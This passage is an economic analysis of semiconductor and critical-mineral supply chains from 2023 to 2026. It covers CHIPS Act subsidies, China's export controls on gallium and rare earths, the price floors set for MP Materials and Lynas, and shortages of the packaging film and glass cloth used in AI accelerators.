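Customers may have mattered more than subsidies. Intel had a $1.5 billion award for its Ohio plant but delayed the opening from 2026 to 2030, and later said it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers. TSMC brought production at its second Arizona plant forward from 2028 to 2027 because of demand for AI chips. It also raised its planned American investment from $65 billion to $165 billion without a larger grant, while the US government was threatening chip tariffs.

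In August 2025 Commerce took a 9.9 percent stake in Intel and dropped the company's remaining milestones, so Intel's funding no longer depends on the company finishing a particular plant. By April 2026 Intel had received its full $7.9 billion, about 60 percent of what Commerce had paid out under the programme.

President Trump told Congress in March 2025 to scrap the Act, arguing that tariffs were a better incentive. Two researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, replied that tariffs alone would not attract enough investment. The Act probably influenced where and when companies built some large chip plants, but nobody has convincingly estimated its total effect. It provides much less evidence on whether subsidies can produce a second source of film or resist, because Commerce hardly tried to create one.

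### Whether suppliers follow the chip plants

Defenders of the Act can reply that Commerce did not need to fund every supplier. Commerce predicted in its documents that large chip plants would attract suppliers to the area. If that prediction is right, a grant to TSMC would eventually bring chemical and materials plants to Arizona.

Some suppliers have followed the chip plants to Arizona. Amkor has expanded its planned Peoria campus to $7 billion, and the gas company Linde agreed to invest about $600 million to supply TSMC in Phoenix. Chip plants use huge amounts of nitrogen and other gases, which are expensive to transport, so gas companies have a strong reason to build near them.

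Chemical makers have been more cautious. The Taiwanese companies LCY Chemical and Chang Chun reportedly delayed or scaled back Arizona projects in 2024, as construction costs rose and the chip plants fell behind schedule. The five materials and equipment factories that Commerce had funded by July 2025 are in New York, Colorado and Michigan, not Arizona. This suggests that many suppliers can serve Arizona from a distance, but the evidence is partial because it leaves out suppliers that built without a grant.

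Packaging film suppliers have even less reason to move production, because they can ship film across an ocean for very little. The American market may also be too small. If the smallest efficient film plant supplies 40 percent of world demand, as in the earlier example, and the United States packages 20 percent of the world's accelerators, an American plant would have to export half its output. It would compete for those sales with Ajinomoto, which is already close to the substrate makers in Asia.

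TSMC's expansion in Japan shows how much easier it is to build chip plants where suppliers already operate. The company finished a plant for older chips in Kumamoto in 2024 and is building a more advanced one next to it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that good relations with Japanese partners and suppliers may have contributed to the decision to expand.

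## China's mineral export controls and the turn to guaranteed prices, 2023 to 2026

The CHIPS Act helped companies build plants but left them exposed to market prices. That risk is greatest in refined metals, where Chinese producers can drive the price below a newcomer's costs. China restricted exports of gallium from 2023 and later of rare earths, and the United States and Japan turned to guaranteed prices. By late 2026 the two main guarantees, for MP Materials in California and Lynas in Australia, covered roughly 9,000 tonnes a year of the more common magnet metals. China was mostly withholding other metals, such as dysprosium and terbium, which producers elsewhere still made in very small amounts.

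### Gallium from alumina plants

The bauxite processed in an alumina refinery contains only about 50 parts per million of gallium. Some of the gallium dissolves during refining, and the operator can either extract it or leave it in the liquid.

Suppose a refinery processes 2 million tonnes of bauxite a year, containing about 100 tonnes of gallium. If the refinery recovered half the gallium and sold it at $500 a kilogram, it would earn $25 million, compared with perhaps $350 million from alumina. A manager has little reason to take on a risky side business of that size. But American manufacturers use only about 20 tonnes of gallium a year, so this one refinery could supply more than twice that amount.

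China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in August 2023. In December 2024, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls, China banned sales of both metals to the United States. It suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. A year later it extended the suspension by only two months, to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A separate ban on sales to American military users has stayed in force.

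At $500 a kilogram, the 20 tonnes would cost $10 million. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that losing all Chinese gallium would reduce American GDP by $3.1 billion, about 300 times as much. That ratio is smaller than the thousand to one in the film example, and the loss would be only about 0.01 percent of the American economy, but preventing it would cost far less. If a government guaranteed the invented refinery $500 a kilogram and the price fell to $300, the guarantee would cost $10 million a year. Even if the chance of a complete cutoff were only 1 percent a year, the expected loss would be $31 million a year.

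Little new gallium production has appeared outside China so far. The Geological Survey's 2026 figures still put China's share of primary production at 99 percent. The suspension may even have made investment harder, because American buyers can get Chinese gallium again but don't know for how long.

### The rare-earth rules

China's rare-earth controls came in several rounds, and some are now on hold.

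| Date | What China restricted | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Seven medium and heavy rare earths, to all countries | Licences still required |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing technology and some foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| January 2026 | Goods with military uses, to Japan | In force |

The April rules cover dysprosium, terbium, yttrium, samarium, gadolinium, lutetium and scandium. Yttrium matters directly to chipmakers because toolmakers coat the insides of etching chambers with yttrium oxide to protect them from corrosive gases. China left out neodymium and praseodymium, the main magnet metals, which refiners usually sell together as NdPr.

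The October rules went much further. A company outside China would have needed Chinese permission to sell certain goods to another foreign country if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1 percent of their value, which is $1 for a $1,000 magnet assembly. Sanderson reports that Chinese lawyers compared the rules to the American ones that cover foreign products made with American technology. Washington has used similar powers over ASML's machines.

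China suspended the October rules after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026, but the day before, the commerce ministry extended it by two months while the two governments negotiated a longer trade deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The truce never covered the April licences, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

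China's ban on exports to Japan followed Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks that Japan would help defend Taiwan. It covers exports to military users and for any other use that could strengthen Japan's armed forces. In February, China barred its exporters from supplying 20 Japanese organisations with the restricted goods and put another 20, including the magnet maker TDK and the carmaker Subaru, on a watch list.

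Retaliation may not have been China's only motive, because it also faced a shortage. Its factories depend on heavy rare earths from Myanmar, where an armed group had seized the main mines and imposed a 20 percent levy. In March 2025, the month before the April controls, Myanmar's exports to China were 89 percent lower than a year earlier. Sanderson suggests that Beijing may have wanted to keep scarce material at home. This is plausible for the April rules, but it does not explain why China singled out Japan nine months later.

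The licences also give China information about foreign supply chains. Applicants must describe the final buyer and use, and German carmakers had to provide a letter with each batch of magnets promising not to use them for military purposes. Many Western companies do not know which of their parts contain Chinese rare earths, so Chinese officials may now understand some of these supply chains better than the buyers do.

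### Magnets recovered, but dysprosium did not

China's magnet exports fell sharply in April and May 2025, and some carmakers had to stop production lines. Chinese officials then began issuing licences, and shipments to the United States were back to their 2024 average by July. China exported more magnets in 2025 than in 2024.

The yearly total does not show the damage from the delay, because later shipments do not help a factory that has already run out of magnets. British imports of Chinese magnets rose 8 percent over 2025 as a whole, but in June they dropped to 59 tonnes, from more than 100 tonnes a year earlier.

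Exports of the metals themselves did not recover in the same way. China exported no dysprosium oxide in May 2025, and its exports of the seven controlled elements fell over the year. Foreign carmakers could usually buy finished Chinese magnets after some delay, but foreign magnet makers struggled to get the dysprosium to make their own. Sanderson considers this the most important effect of the April controls, which, like the old export quotas, gave magnet makers a reason to operate in China.

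### Japan's shortage in 2026

Japan had spent fifteen years preparing for another embargo, so 2026 was a good test of what it had achieved.

Japan imported 13 tonnes of dysprosium–iron alloy, which magnet makers use to add dysprosium, in the first half of 2026. This was 82 percent less than in the first half of 2024, according to the Chinese-language edition of Global Times, which cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Imports of yttrium oxide fell 74 percent, to 204 tonnes. For these comparisons, 2024 is a better baseline than 2025 because the licences had already disrupted trade in 2025.

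None of the dysprosium alloy came from China in January, February, May or June. Chinese customs figures reported by the Thai news agency Infoquest suggest a longer halt, with no dysprosium or terbium going to Japan between November 2025 and May 2026. The two countries' figures do not quite match, perhaps because the countries classify alloys differently. If the Chinese figures are right, the shipments stopped about two months before China announced the ban. Something similar happened in 2010, when traders reported a halt that the Chinese government never acknowledged.

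Japan fared worse than other buyers. China's exports of the seven controlled elements to Japan fell 51 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 16 percent worldwide. In July, its magnet exports to Japan fell 52.2 percent, compared with only 3.6 percent overall (News On Japan, *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July*). In August, magnet exports to Japan were down by a smaller 17.1 percent from the previous year, but exports of rare-earth compounds to Japan were still down 48 percent (China Economic Review, *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue*, 2026). By July, company filings showed the mineral shortage starting to affect the wider Japanese economy (Sugiyama and Suzuki, *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed*, 2026).

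Japan's earlier efforts had mostly secured neodymium and praseodymium, while China was now withholding dysprosium and terbium. A single figure for "rare-earth imports" hid this mismatch, because a few dozen tonnes of dysprosium barely change a total that includes thousands of tonnes of cheaper material.

The investment in Lynas was still worthwhile. In 2023 Japan's state resources agency, JOGMEC, and the trading house Sojitz put another A$200 million into the company to help it produce heavy rare earths. Lynas made its first commercial dysprosium in May 2025, a month after China's export licensing began. Without that money, Japan might have had no supplier outside China. Japan also had years of practice at making magnets with less dysprosium, which presumably softened the shortage, although nobody seems to have measured by how much.

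### Different prices inside and outside China

The licences made heavy rare earths more expensive outside China than inside, as the old export quotas had done. According to the price-reporting company Argus, dysprosium and terbium prices outside China rose four- to fivefold after the April controls, and yttrium prices at one point rose about 140-fold.

High prices outside China make a new refinery look profitable, but it will take years to build, and China could bring those prices down in a few weeks by issuing more export licences. Lenders have good reason to be careful after Molycorp's bankruptcy.

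China does not restrict exports of NdPr in the same way. Foreign producers mostly sell at Chinese prices, which depend heavily on how much Beijing allows its two state-backed groups to mine and refine. In 2023 and 2024 Beijing raised their quotas, which helped push prices down and made foreign projects harder to finance. Since 2025 the quotas have been secret, and they now also cover imported ore, which gives Beijing closer control over total supply. Foreign miners therefore cannot easily tell whether a good price will last.

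China's tax system also gives its magnet exporters a price advantage. Chinese prices for rare-earth metals include 13 percent value-added tax. A magnet maker in China gets the tax back when it exports the magnet, but a foreign company that buys the metal does not. If the quoted price is $113 a kilogram, the Chinese magnet maker in effect pays $100 and its foreign competitor pays $113.

This hurts a foreign refinery's customers but does not directly hurt the refinery, which can charge the same $113. China also charges duty and the same tax on imported rare-earth oxides and metals, so the refinery has little chance of selling them there. It needs magnet makers in other countries, which start with a cost disadvantage against Chinese ones. A price guarantee for the refinery does not remove that disadvantage.

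### How the American price floor works

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense agreed to guarantee MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine, $110 a kilogram for its NdPr. The guarantee took effect on 1 October. For each quarter, the government pays

$$\text{payment} = (110 - P) \times Q$$

where P is the average benchmark price in dollars per kilogram and Q is the number of kilograms covered. It owes nothing if P is above $110. The guarantee covers both what the company sells and what it produces and stockpiles, as MP Materials (2026) explained in its annual results.

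The price floor was well above the market price. In 2024, MP Materials sold NdPr for an average of about $51 per kilogram, less than half the guaranteed price, and lost $65 million.

The government paid $51.0 million for the last quarter of 2025. The payment covered stockpiled material as well as the 562 tonnes sold, so it came to less than $91 a kilogram. The company reported adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation of $39.2 million for the quarter. Without the guarantee, it would have lost about $12 million by the same measure.

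Under the deal, MP Materials stopped selling to China, which had been buying its partly processed ore. Sales of that ore brought in $144 million in 2024, about 70 percent of the company's revenue. The United States was therefore paying to make up for the lost sales to China as well as to protect the company against low prices.

The guarantee does not account for all of MP Materials' growth. NdPr production doubled to 2,599 tonnes in 2025, but the company had already produced 1,881 tonnes before the guarantee took effect, more than in all of 2024. The guarantee probably mattered more for later investment, since it promised that the government would pay if prices fell, a protection Molycorp's investors never had. MP Materials sold $747.5 million of new shares in 2025 and began building a second, much larger magnet factory in 2026.

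### The Lynas contract and who pays

In March 2026 Lynas agreed to supply 5,000 tonnes of NdPr a year to Japan Australia Rare Earths, a joint venture of JOGMEC and Sojitz. The minimum price is again $110 a kilogram. Lynas also agreed to reserve up to 75 percent of its heavy rare-earth oxides for Japan, according to Caixin's *After China Curbs, Japan Secures 75% of Lynas’ Heavy Rare Earths* (2026).

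The new contract sets a minimum price, which the 2010 deal apparently lacked. Lynas was producing NdPr at a rate of about 8,300 tonnes a year in the third quarter of 2026, so the contract would cover about 60 percent of its output.

The table shows how much each guarantee would add to the producer's annual income if MP Materials sold 4,000 tonnes a year, about its current rate. It excludes stockpiled material.

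| Market price per kilogram | MP Materials, 4,000 tonnes | Lynas, 5,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| $51, MP's average in 2024 | $236 million | $295 million |
| $71, MP's average in early 2026 | $156 million | $195 million |
| $102, roughly the level in late 2026 | $32 million | $40 million |
| $120, a spot price in March 2026 | $0 | $0 |

American taxpayers pay the amounts in the MP Materials column. The company's customers still pay the market price, so a magnet maker that buys from it does not fall further behind its Chinese competitors when prices drop.

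In the Lynas column, the buyer pays for the price guarantee. The joint venture would have to buy NdPr at $110 when the same material cost $51 elsewhere. It could resell at a loss, which would cost JOGMEC and Sojitz money, or pass the higher price on to Japanese magnet makers. Passing it on would be risky because their magnets compete with magnets from China.

Unlike the 1986 price floor on memory chips, which mostly benefited the dominant Japanese producers, the new guarantees pay only companies trying to compete with the dominant supplier.

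China still has a lot of influence over how much the guarantee costs the US government. Sanderson notes that the guarantee uses prices from Asian Metal, a Beijing company, because so little trade happens outside China. If Beijing raised its quotas and the price fell from $102 to $51, the yearly cost would rise from $32 million to $236 million. But China has less reason to push the price down now that it cannot expect to bankrupt MP Materials.

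### What happened when prices rose

NdPr prices rose soon after the guarantee began. Reuters reported in February 2026 that they had passed the $110 floor, and Argus put the American spot price at $120 on 5 March.

Even so, the government paid MP Materials $42.3 million for the first quarter. The contract uses a quarterly average price, which a few weeks of high prices may not have lifted above $110 a kilogram. Prices in China may also have been lower than in the United States. The company's sales brought in only about $71 a kilogram that quarter, which suggests it was still selling much of its output at earlier prices.

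The gap had narrowed a lot by autumn. MP Materials was getting about $100 a kilogram and expected the guarantee to add roughly $8 a kilogram in the fourth quarter (Griffin, 2026, *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). On expected sales of 1,000 tonnes, the guarantee would pay about $8 million, less than a sixth of the payment a year earlier.

This fits the earlier argument that a believable guarantee can end up costing little, but it does not show that the guarantee discouraged China from cutting prices. Prices would probably have risen anyway, because demand from electric cars and wind turbines was growing and Chinese supply was tight for other reasons. The guarantee will be harder to sustain when supply is plentiful and Congress faces a bill of $200 million or more for a metal that anyone can buy cheaply from China.

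The US government received preferred shares in MP Materials and a warrant to buy more stock. If the company does well, gains on these could offset some of the payments.

Lynas also benefited from higher market prices. Its average selling price reached a record A$102.1 a kilogram in the third quarter of 2026, up 88 percent in a year, according to International Business Times' *Lynas Shares Reverse Early Slide to Close Up 4%* (2026). This average is in Australian dollars and includes much cheaper rare earths such as lanthanum, so it cannot be compared directly with the $110 floor. Lynas attributed the increase to better market prices, contracts with minimum prices and more sales that bundled light and heavy rare earths. Bundling may give Lynas some of the security of a guarantee without government money, since a customer that badly needs dysprosium will probably agree to buy NdPr as well.

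### The price floors cover the wrong metals

Both floors apply to NdPr, which foreign buyers can still get from China. The April controls and Japan's shortages mainly concern heavy rare earths.

This makes some sense, since a rare-earth mine earns most of its income from NdPr. If low NdPr prices closed Lynas or Mountain Pass, their output of heavy rare earths would stop too.

But Mountain Pass has very little dysprosium. A mine with average ore of the same type would produce only about 7 tonnes of dysprosium a year alongside 4,000 tonnes of NdPr. Japan alone imported ten times that much in dysprosium–iron alloy in the first half of 2024. MP Materials has several hundred tonnes of stockpiled material to refine, but it would probably need ore from other mines to be a large supplier for long.

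Japan's claim on 75 percent of Lynas's heavy rare earth output deals with the shortage more directly and is fairly close to the full purchase commitment that Tagami proposed. Buyers in every other country would have to compete for the remaining quarter. The US Department of Defense also has a $96 million supply agreement with Lynas. Malaysia, where Lynas refines its ore, has been scrutinising that agreement since a parliamentary committee reviewed it (Jamasmie (2026), in *Malaysia probes Lynas’ Pentagon rare earths deal*).

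### New production and new announcements

By December 2026 only a few companies outside China were producing heavy rare earths or turning them into usable metal.

| Company or project | What it makes or plans to make | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Lynas, Malaysia | Separated dysprosium and terbium | Producing since 2025, with an expansion under way |
| MP Materials, California | Separated dysprosium and terbium | First equipment running; commercial output due in the fourth quarter of 2026 |
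| Less Common Metals, England | Magnet metals and alloys, light and heavy | Producing, but needs oxides from other companies |
| Caremag, France | Refined heavy rare earths | JOGMEC and its partner investing up to €110 million |
| Toyota Tsusho, Namibia | Heavy rare earths from a new mine | In development |

Lynas is the only new source of separated heavy rare earths that has clearly reached commercial production. It plans to process 5,000 tonnes of heavy rare-earth feedstock a year, only part of which is dysprosium or terbium. A second source can also be fragile. Lynas expected to close its Malaysian plant for about a month of maintenance in the last quarter of 2026, while Japan was still short of heavy rare earths.

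MP Materials (2025) had aimed to start up its heavy rare-earth equipment in mid-2026. The first circuits were running by November, and the company expected commercial production before the end of the year. Its chief operating officer warned that even small faults in such equipment can cause delays of several weeks. The company does not expect to produce samarium or gadolinium, also on China's April list, until 2028.

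Less Common Metals can make about 2,500 tonnes of alloys a year. It is the only company outside China that has shown it can produce both light and heavy magnet metals at scale, but a lack of dysprosium oxide could leave its equipment idle.

The mines and refineries that Japan is supporting will take longer. JOGMEC agreed in July 2026 to invest up to $33.9 million in the Namibian project, according to Mining Weekly's *Japan's Jogmec to invest up to $34m* (2026). Japan also plans to begin industrial-scale trials in 2027, mining mud from the deep seabed near Minamitorishima, a remote Pacific island. Neither project will help Japanese magnet makers in the current shortage.

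Magnet factories have attracted much more investment. Companies have announced or begun building plants in the United States that could make up to 50,000 tonnes of neodymium magnets a year, while the country imports only about 3,000 tonnes. Even if many of these plans fail, the United States could soon have more magnet capacity than its supply of dysprosium and terbium can support. Cheap magnets for small motors do not always need these heavy rare earths, but American factories would find it hardest to compete with China on such magnets.

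MP Materials has completed qualification for its magnets. It expected to ship the first ones to General Motors before the end of 2026 and to begin supplying Apple in 2027. The company warned investors that sales would start slowly, because customers would use up existing stocks first and introduce the new magnets one vehicle programme or plant at a time.

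## Shortages of packaging film and glass cloth, and who paid for new capacity

MP Materials and Lynas needed guaranteed prices because the market for their metals could collapse. The makers of packaging film and glass cloth had the opposite problem, because AI companies wanted more than they could supply. Governments did little to cause this boom, so it gives some idea of what strong demand can do without a tariff or a price floor. By late 2026, chip buyers had promised billions of dollars for new substrate plants. Those plants will still need film from Ajinomoto and cloth from Nittobo, and neither company was on Nvidia's published lists of the suppliers it was supporting.

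### From bare chips to a finished package

An accelerator's processor and memory stacks exchange so much data that they need thousands of connections, packed more tightly than a circuit board allows. In its CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate") process, TSMC first bonds the chips side by side onto an interposer, a thin slice of material, often silicon, whose very fine wiring connects them. It then mounts the interposer on a substrate, which spreads the connections far enough apart to solder them to a circuit board.

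The substrate maker starts with a stiff core of glass cloth and resin. It presses a sheet of ABF onto each side, bakes it until it hardens, drills tiny holes with a laser and plates copper on top to form wires. Then it adds the next sheet. The film stops the wires in one layer from touching the wires in the next.

Larger packages use much more of both materials. If a package doubles in area and goes from 16 layers of film to 20 (invented but plausible numbers), it needs twice as much cloth and 2.5 times as much film. A defect in a larger package also wastes more material. *The ABF substrate data center roadmap* (Uko, 2026) lists growing accelerator packages and soaring demand as causes of the supply problems.

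### Why ordinary glass bends the package

Materials shrink as they cool, and a circuit board normally shrinks more than silicon. The mismatch between the two is

$$\text{mismatch} = (\alpha_{\text{board}} - \alpha_{\text{silicon}}) \times L \times \Delta T$$

where α is the fraction by which a material grows or shrinks per degree, L is the width of the silicon and ΔT is the change in temperature. For silicon, α is about 3 millionths. Suppose the board's figure is 12 millionths, the interposer is 60 millimetres wide, and the package cools by 200 degrees after soldering. The board then shrinks by 0.108 millimetres more than the silicon. The solder bumps between them are only about a tenth of a millimetre across, so they may crack, or the whole package may curl.

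A board that expands by 6 millionths per degree would cut the mismatch by two-thirds, to 0.036 millimetres. Manufacturers use T-glass for this reason, since it expands roughly half as much as ordinary glass fibre. Small packages often don't need it, but for a given curvature the height of the bend grows with the square of the width, so a package twice as wide is four times as far from flat.

### How two companies got almost the whole market

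Ajinomoto, best known for the seasoning MSG, developed its film in the late 1990s, when substrate makers still spread liquid insulation on their boards and waited for it to dry. A ready-made film was quicker and more even. Processor makers adopted it, and substrate makers then set up their production lines around it. James (2026), in *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*, put Ajinomoto's share at over 95 percent in August 2026.

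Nittobo is more than a century old and has long made glass fibre for building insulation and car parts. In August, Kojima (2026), in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, put Nittobo's share of glass cloth for advanced chip packages at over 90 percent. Wang (2026), in *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens*, covers the broader market for high-end cloth and names Nittobo and Taiwan Glass as the two largest suppliers. That market also includes cloth that helps fast signals travel through server boards, so a large supplier there isn't necessarily a real alternative for T-glass.

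Both materials are hard for a rival to make. T-glass melts at a higher temperature than ordinary glass, and the maker has to draw it into very fine threads without breaks or bubbles. A bubble can leave a hollow channel along a thread, where copper may later creep and cause a short circuit. A rival film maker may understand the basic chemistry but still has to get the right combination of insulation, adhesion to copper and behaviour under the laser.

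A new cloth also has to satisfy several companies in turn. Nittobo sells its cloth to laminate makers, which add resin and copper foil and sell the sheets to substrate makers. The substrate maker supplies the packaging company, which works for the chip designer. Any of these companies can object to the new cloth, and most would save very little money by accepting it.

### Three years of shortage

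Kojima reports that executives at Japanese laminate makers have been telling investors since about 2024 that they cannot get enough glass cloth to sell more. By August 2026, the shortage had lasted nearly three years. Nvidia had approached Nittobo directly, although several companies stand between them in the supply chain. A Nittobo executive told Kojima that the company previously had no occasion to talk to chip designers.

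The finished substrates were also in short supply. In July 2026, *AI demand pushes global ABF substrate market into shortage* (Wang, 2026) predicted that supply would stay tight through 2028. The evidence for a film shortage is weaker, because most reports describe a lack of substrates, which a shortage of glass cloth or too few production lines could also cause.

At a Taipei trade show in October, the Taiwanese substrate maker Kinsus said materials were the real risk to its plans and the risk of late equipment was relatively controllable. It estimated that T-glass supply was 5 to 15 percent short and that the gap would widen in 2027, according to Second Order by TKN's *Semiconductors Stack* (2026), a page on an investor blog. Wu (2026) had argued the opposite a month earlier in *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment*. Both could be right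 about different factories, but Kinsus buys both the cloth and the equipment, so its view of the near term probably deserves more weight.

Prices rose surprisingly little. The same blog expected thin cloth and laminate to cost 10 to 15 percent more from November, whereas in the earlier film example, a 10 percent shortage with very little substitution raised the price about eightfold. The comparison is rough because the blog's figure covers more than T-glass and only the latest increase. Still, suppliers seem to have made customers wait instead of charging whatever the most desperate one would pay. That keeps long-standing customers happy, but it gives a potential new supplier a much weaker price signal than the value of the missing chips would justify.

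### What Nittobo is spending

Nittobo announced in 2025 that it would spend ¥15 billion, about $102 million, on new facilities. The goal was to triple its T-glass cloth capacity by 2027 (Wang and Strom, *Nittobo to triple T-Glass cloth capacity by 2027*). In November 2026 the company added another ¥20 billion, about $127 million, to reach 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 capacity by fiscal 2029, according to Li (2026), in *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*. Nittobo's fiscal 2029 ends in March 2030.

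Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in its fiscal second quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Targets 2.5 Times Current Substrate Capacity Over Three Years* (2026). Most of that came from data centre equipment, and it excludes what data centre owners spent on buildings, power and other companies' chips. At that rate, customers spent as much with Nvidia every three hours as Nittobo added to its expansion plan. The market for the cloth is tiny in comparison. Nittobo expected sales of ¥77.8 billion in the year to March 2027 from its whole electronic materials business, which includes other kinds of glass, according to the research firm TrendForce. That is about $490 million, or roughly 0.13 percent of Nvidia's annual revenue if every quarter matched its fiscal second quarter.

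The delay may matter more than the cost. Companies often build a large data centre in one or two years, but the full increase in T-glass will take more than three. The first cloth from Nittobo's new Fukushima plant is due in July 2027. Sean (2026), in *What Does Nittobo Do?*, an article on the same investor blog, identifies furnaces for the special glass yarn as the main constraint, since new looms are little use without more yarn.

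This might explain an apparent delay. The 2025 plan was to triple cloth capacity by 2027, but Nittobo now expects to reach three times its fiscal 2025 level in the year to March 2029. The two targets may use different baselines, so the delay could be smaller than it looks.

According to TrendForce, Nittobo has also warned that tripling its capacity may not be enough. It plans to reach 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 capacity over four years, which is growth of about 38 percent a year. Nvidia wants 2.5 times as much substrate capacity within three years, or about 36 percent growth a year. If other buyers' demand grows at a similar rate, Nittobo will roughly keep pace but won't close the existing shortage.

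### Why a sole supplier might build too little

Nittobo does not seem to lack money. Sean finds that it is using its own cash to fund this year's capital spending, which rose to ¥45 billion from ¥21.7 billion the year before. It made a net profit of ¥41.8 billion in the year to March 2026, although Quartr's *Nitto Boseki (3110) Q4 2026 earnings summary* attributes the jump in profit to gains from selling assets.

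Nittobo has reasons to be cautious about demand. Kojima reports that an earlier expansion, meant for 5G telecoms equipment, missed its forecast until AI companies took up the capacity. Nittobo's annual securities report shows ordinary profit, a Japanese measure of profit before tax and one-off items, falling from ¥8.1 billion in the year to March 2022 to ¥6.1 billion the next year, then rising to ¥21.5 billion by the year to March 2026. These figures include insulation and other businesses, so they don't show how much the 5G shortfall cost. But managers who had recently built too early would understandably want firm orders before expanding again.

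Suppose a new glass cloth line costs Nittobo ¥20 billion and earns ¥5 billion a year until demand slumps, then nothing. Nittobo makes ¥10 billion if the boom lasts six years but loses ¥5 billion if it lasts three. Its customers would much rather it built the line, because a shortage costs them far more than a few billion yen. They could guarantee that Nittobo recovers its ¥20 billion by promising to pay for four years of output, whether or not they needed it.

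Fear of another slump seems to explain why Nittobo is building in stages better than a wish to keep cloth scarce does. A supplier with 90 percent of the market earns more on all its existing cloth when cloth is scarce, so building too much would hurt its profits. Nittobo's electronic materials business expected an operating profit of ¥28 billion on sales of ¥77.8 billion, a margin of 36 percent. Protecting those profits may have slowed the company at some stage, but that motive fits badly with its plan to more than triple capacity and its fairly modest price rises.

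### Chip buyers start paying for substrate plants

Further down the chain, chip companies have taken on some of the risk that AI demand will fall by prepaying suppliers for products they will receive later. The supplier usually deducts the prepayment from future bills, so the arrangement works like a loan combined with a commitment to buy future output.

Some of these deals are better confirmed than others. On 21 October 2026 Nvidia announced agreements with six suppliers covering substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes commitments worth billions of dollars, with the extra supply arriving in 2027 and 2028. According to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, they include a multibillion-dollar prepayment to Ibiden and a capacity reservation with Unimicron of Taiwan.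 *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* (Wang, 2026) reports that AMD has separately invested in its suppliers' capacity.

The figures for Samsung Electro-Mechanics, a Korean component maker, are much less certain. Reuters' *Samsung Electro-Mechanics gets $2.8 billion chip investment from Tesla, Nvidia, report says* (2026) relayed a Korean newspaper report that Tesla and Nvidia would put 3.7 trillion won into its substrate plants. According to a second Wallstreetcn article, Nvidia's share of about 2.6 trillion won was the newspaper's own estimate, and Nvidia had not published a figure. EconoTimes' *Samsung and NVIDIA Expand South Korean Substrate Output for AI Chips* (2026) noted that the companies had confirmed neither the total nor Tesla's role.

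Samsung Electro-Mechanics confirmed a multiyear agreement with Nvidia for dedicated production at Sejong and Busan. Evertiq's *Nvidia and Samsung Electro-Mechanics co-invest in ABF substrate capacity* (2026) describes it as a joint investment. *Samsung Electro-Mechanics expands substrate, MLCC supply to Nvidia* (Nam, 2026) reports that the companies widened the deal in November and allowed for additional financial support from Nvidia. Nvidia's involvement is well established, but the 3.7 trillion won figure remains unconfirmed. If it is right, the two buyers would be covering almost 87 percent of the 4.27 trillion won Sejong expansion.

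A similar but weaker report comes from Taiwan. Second Order by TKN cites industry talk, reported in a Taiwanese newspaper, that Intel, Nvidia and AMD had paid local substrate makers more than NT$100 billion in deposits. Those makers had announced NT$161.2 billion of new plants in 2026.

Nvidia also has a plan with Amkor to increase interposer capacity in South Korea by more than 300 percent by the end of 2028. This could give Nvidia a partial second source for packaging, which TSMC dominates, well before Amkor's subsidised Arizona plant reaches full output.

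### Whether the buyers' money brought capacity sooner

The table lists the main projects with reported dates. Some of the buyers' deals expand existing sites, which usually brings capacity into production sooner than building new ones.

| New capacity | Who is paying | Approved or announced | Supply due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nittobo cloth, Fukushima | Nittobo, with a Japanese government subsidy | August 2025 | July 2027 |
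| Unimicron substrates, Taiwan | Nvidia has reserved capacity | October 2026 | From second quarter of 2027 |
| Kinsus substrates, Taiwan | Nvidia has made a multiyear agreement | November 2026 | From second half of 2027 |
| Ibiden substrates, Ono | Ibiden, with a Nvidia prepayment | By October 2026 | From first quarter of 2028 |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics substrates, Sejong | The company, reportedly with Nvidia and Tesla | September 2026 | September 2028 |
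| Further Ibiden substrates, Ono | Ibiden | November 2026 | Year starting April 2030 |

The buyers decided quickly. Nvidia announced the Kinsus agreement less than a month after its October deals, while the American programme for small chip suppliers had not promised any grants more than a year after it opened. Samsung Electro-Mechanics could also supply Nvidia immediately from existing lines, sooner than any grant for a new building could have added supply.

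It is harder to show that prepayments sped up construction. Samsung Electro-Mechanics announced the Sejong expansion three weeks before the Nvidia agreement (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Electro-Mechanics to invest $3.14 bil. for substrate plant in Sejong*). The companies were probably already negotiating, so Nvidia may have influenced the decision, but the dates alone are not enough to establish this. The project will take about two years to reach mass production, about as long as Nittobo's subsidised cloth plant.

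Japan's government helped pay for new glass cloth capacity. According to a Japanese trade ministry summary of the Fukushima plan, the supported work costs ¥7.2 billion, and the subsidy is at most ¥2.4 billion, or about $15 million. The plan would raise Nittobo's capacity for this type of cloth by around 200 percent and keep production going for at least ten years. The subsidy is only about 5 percent of what Nittobo intends to invest this year, so the company may well have built the plant without it. The ten-year plan could still help buyers if demand drops and Nittobo considers closing a line.

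Nvidia named nine suppliers across its October and November announcements, but not Nittobo or Ajinomoto. One of them, the Taiwanese testing company King Yuan Electronics, received a $1.1 billion prepayment for facilities in the United States, almost nine times the amount Nittobo added to its cloth expansion in November. Materials were similarly neglected in CHIPS Act grants. Nvidia may have private arrangements with the film and cloth makers, and money may not be what Nittobo needs most. But a long purchase commitment would reduce Nittobo's risk at very little cost to Nvidia.

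### More capacity from mostly the same companies

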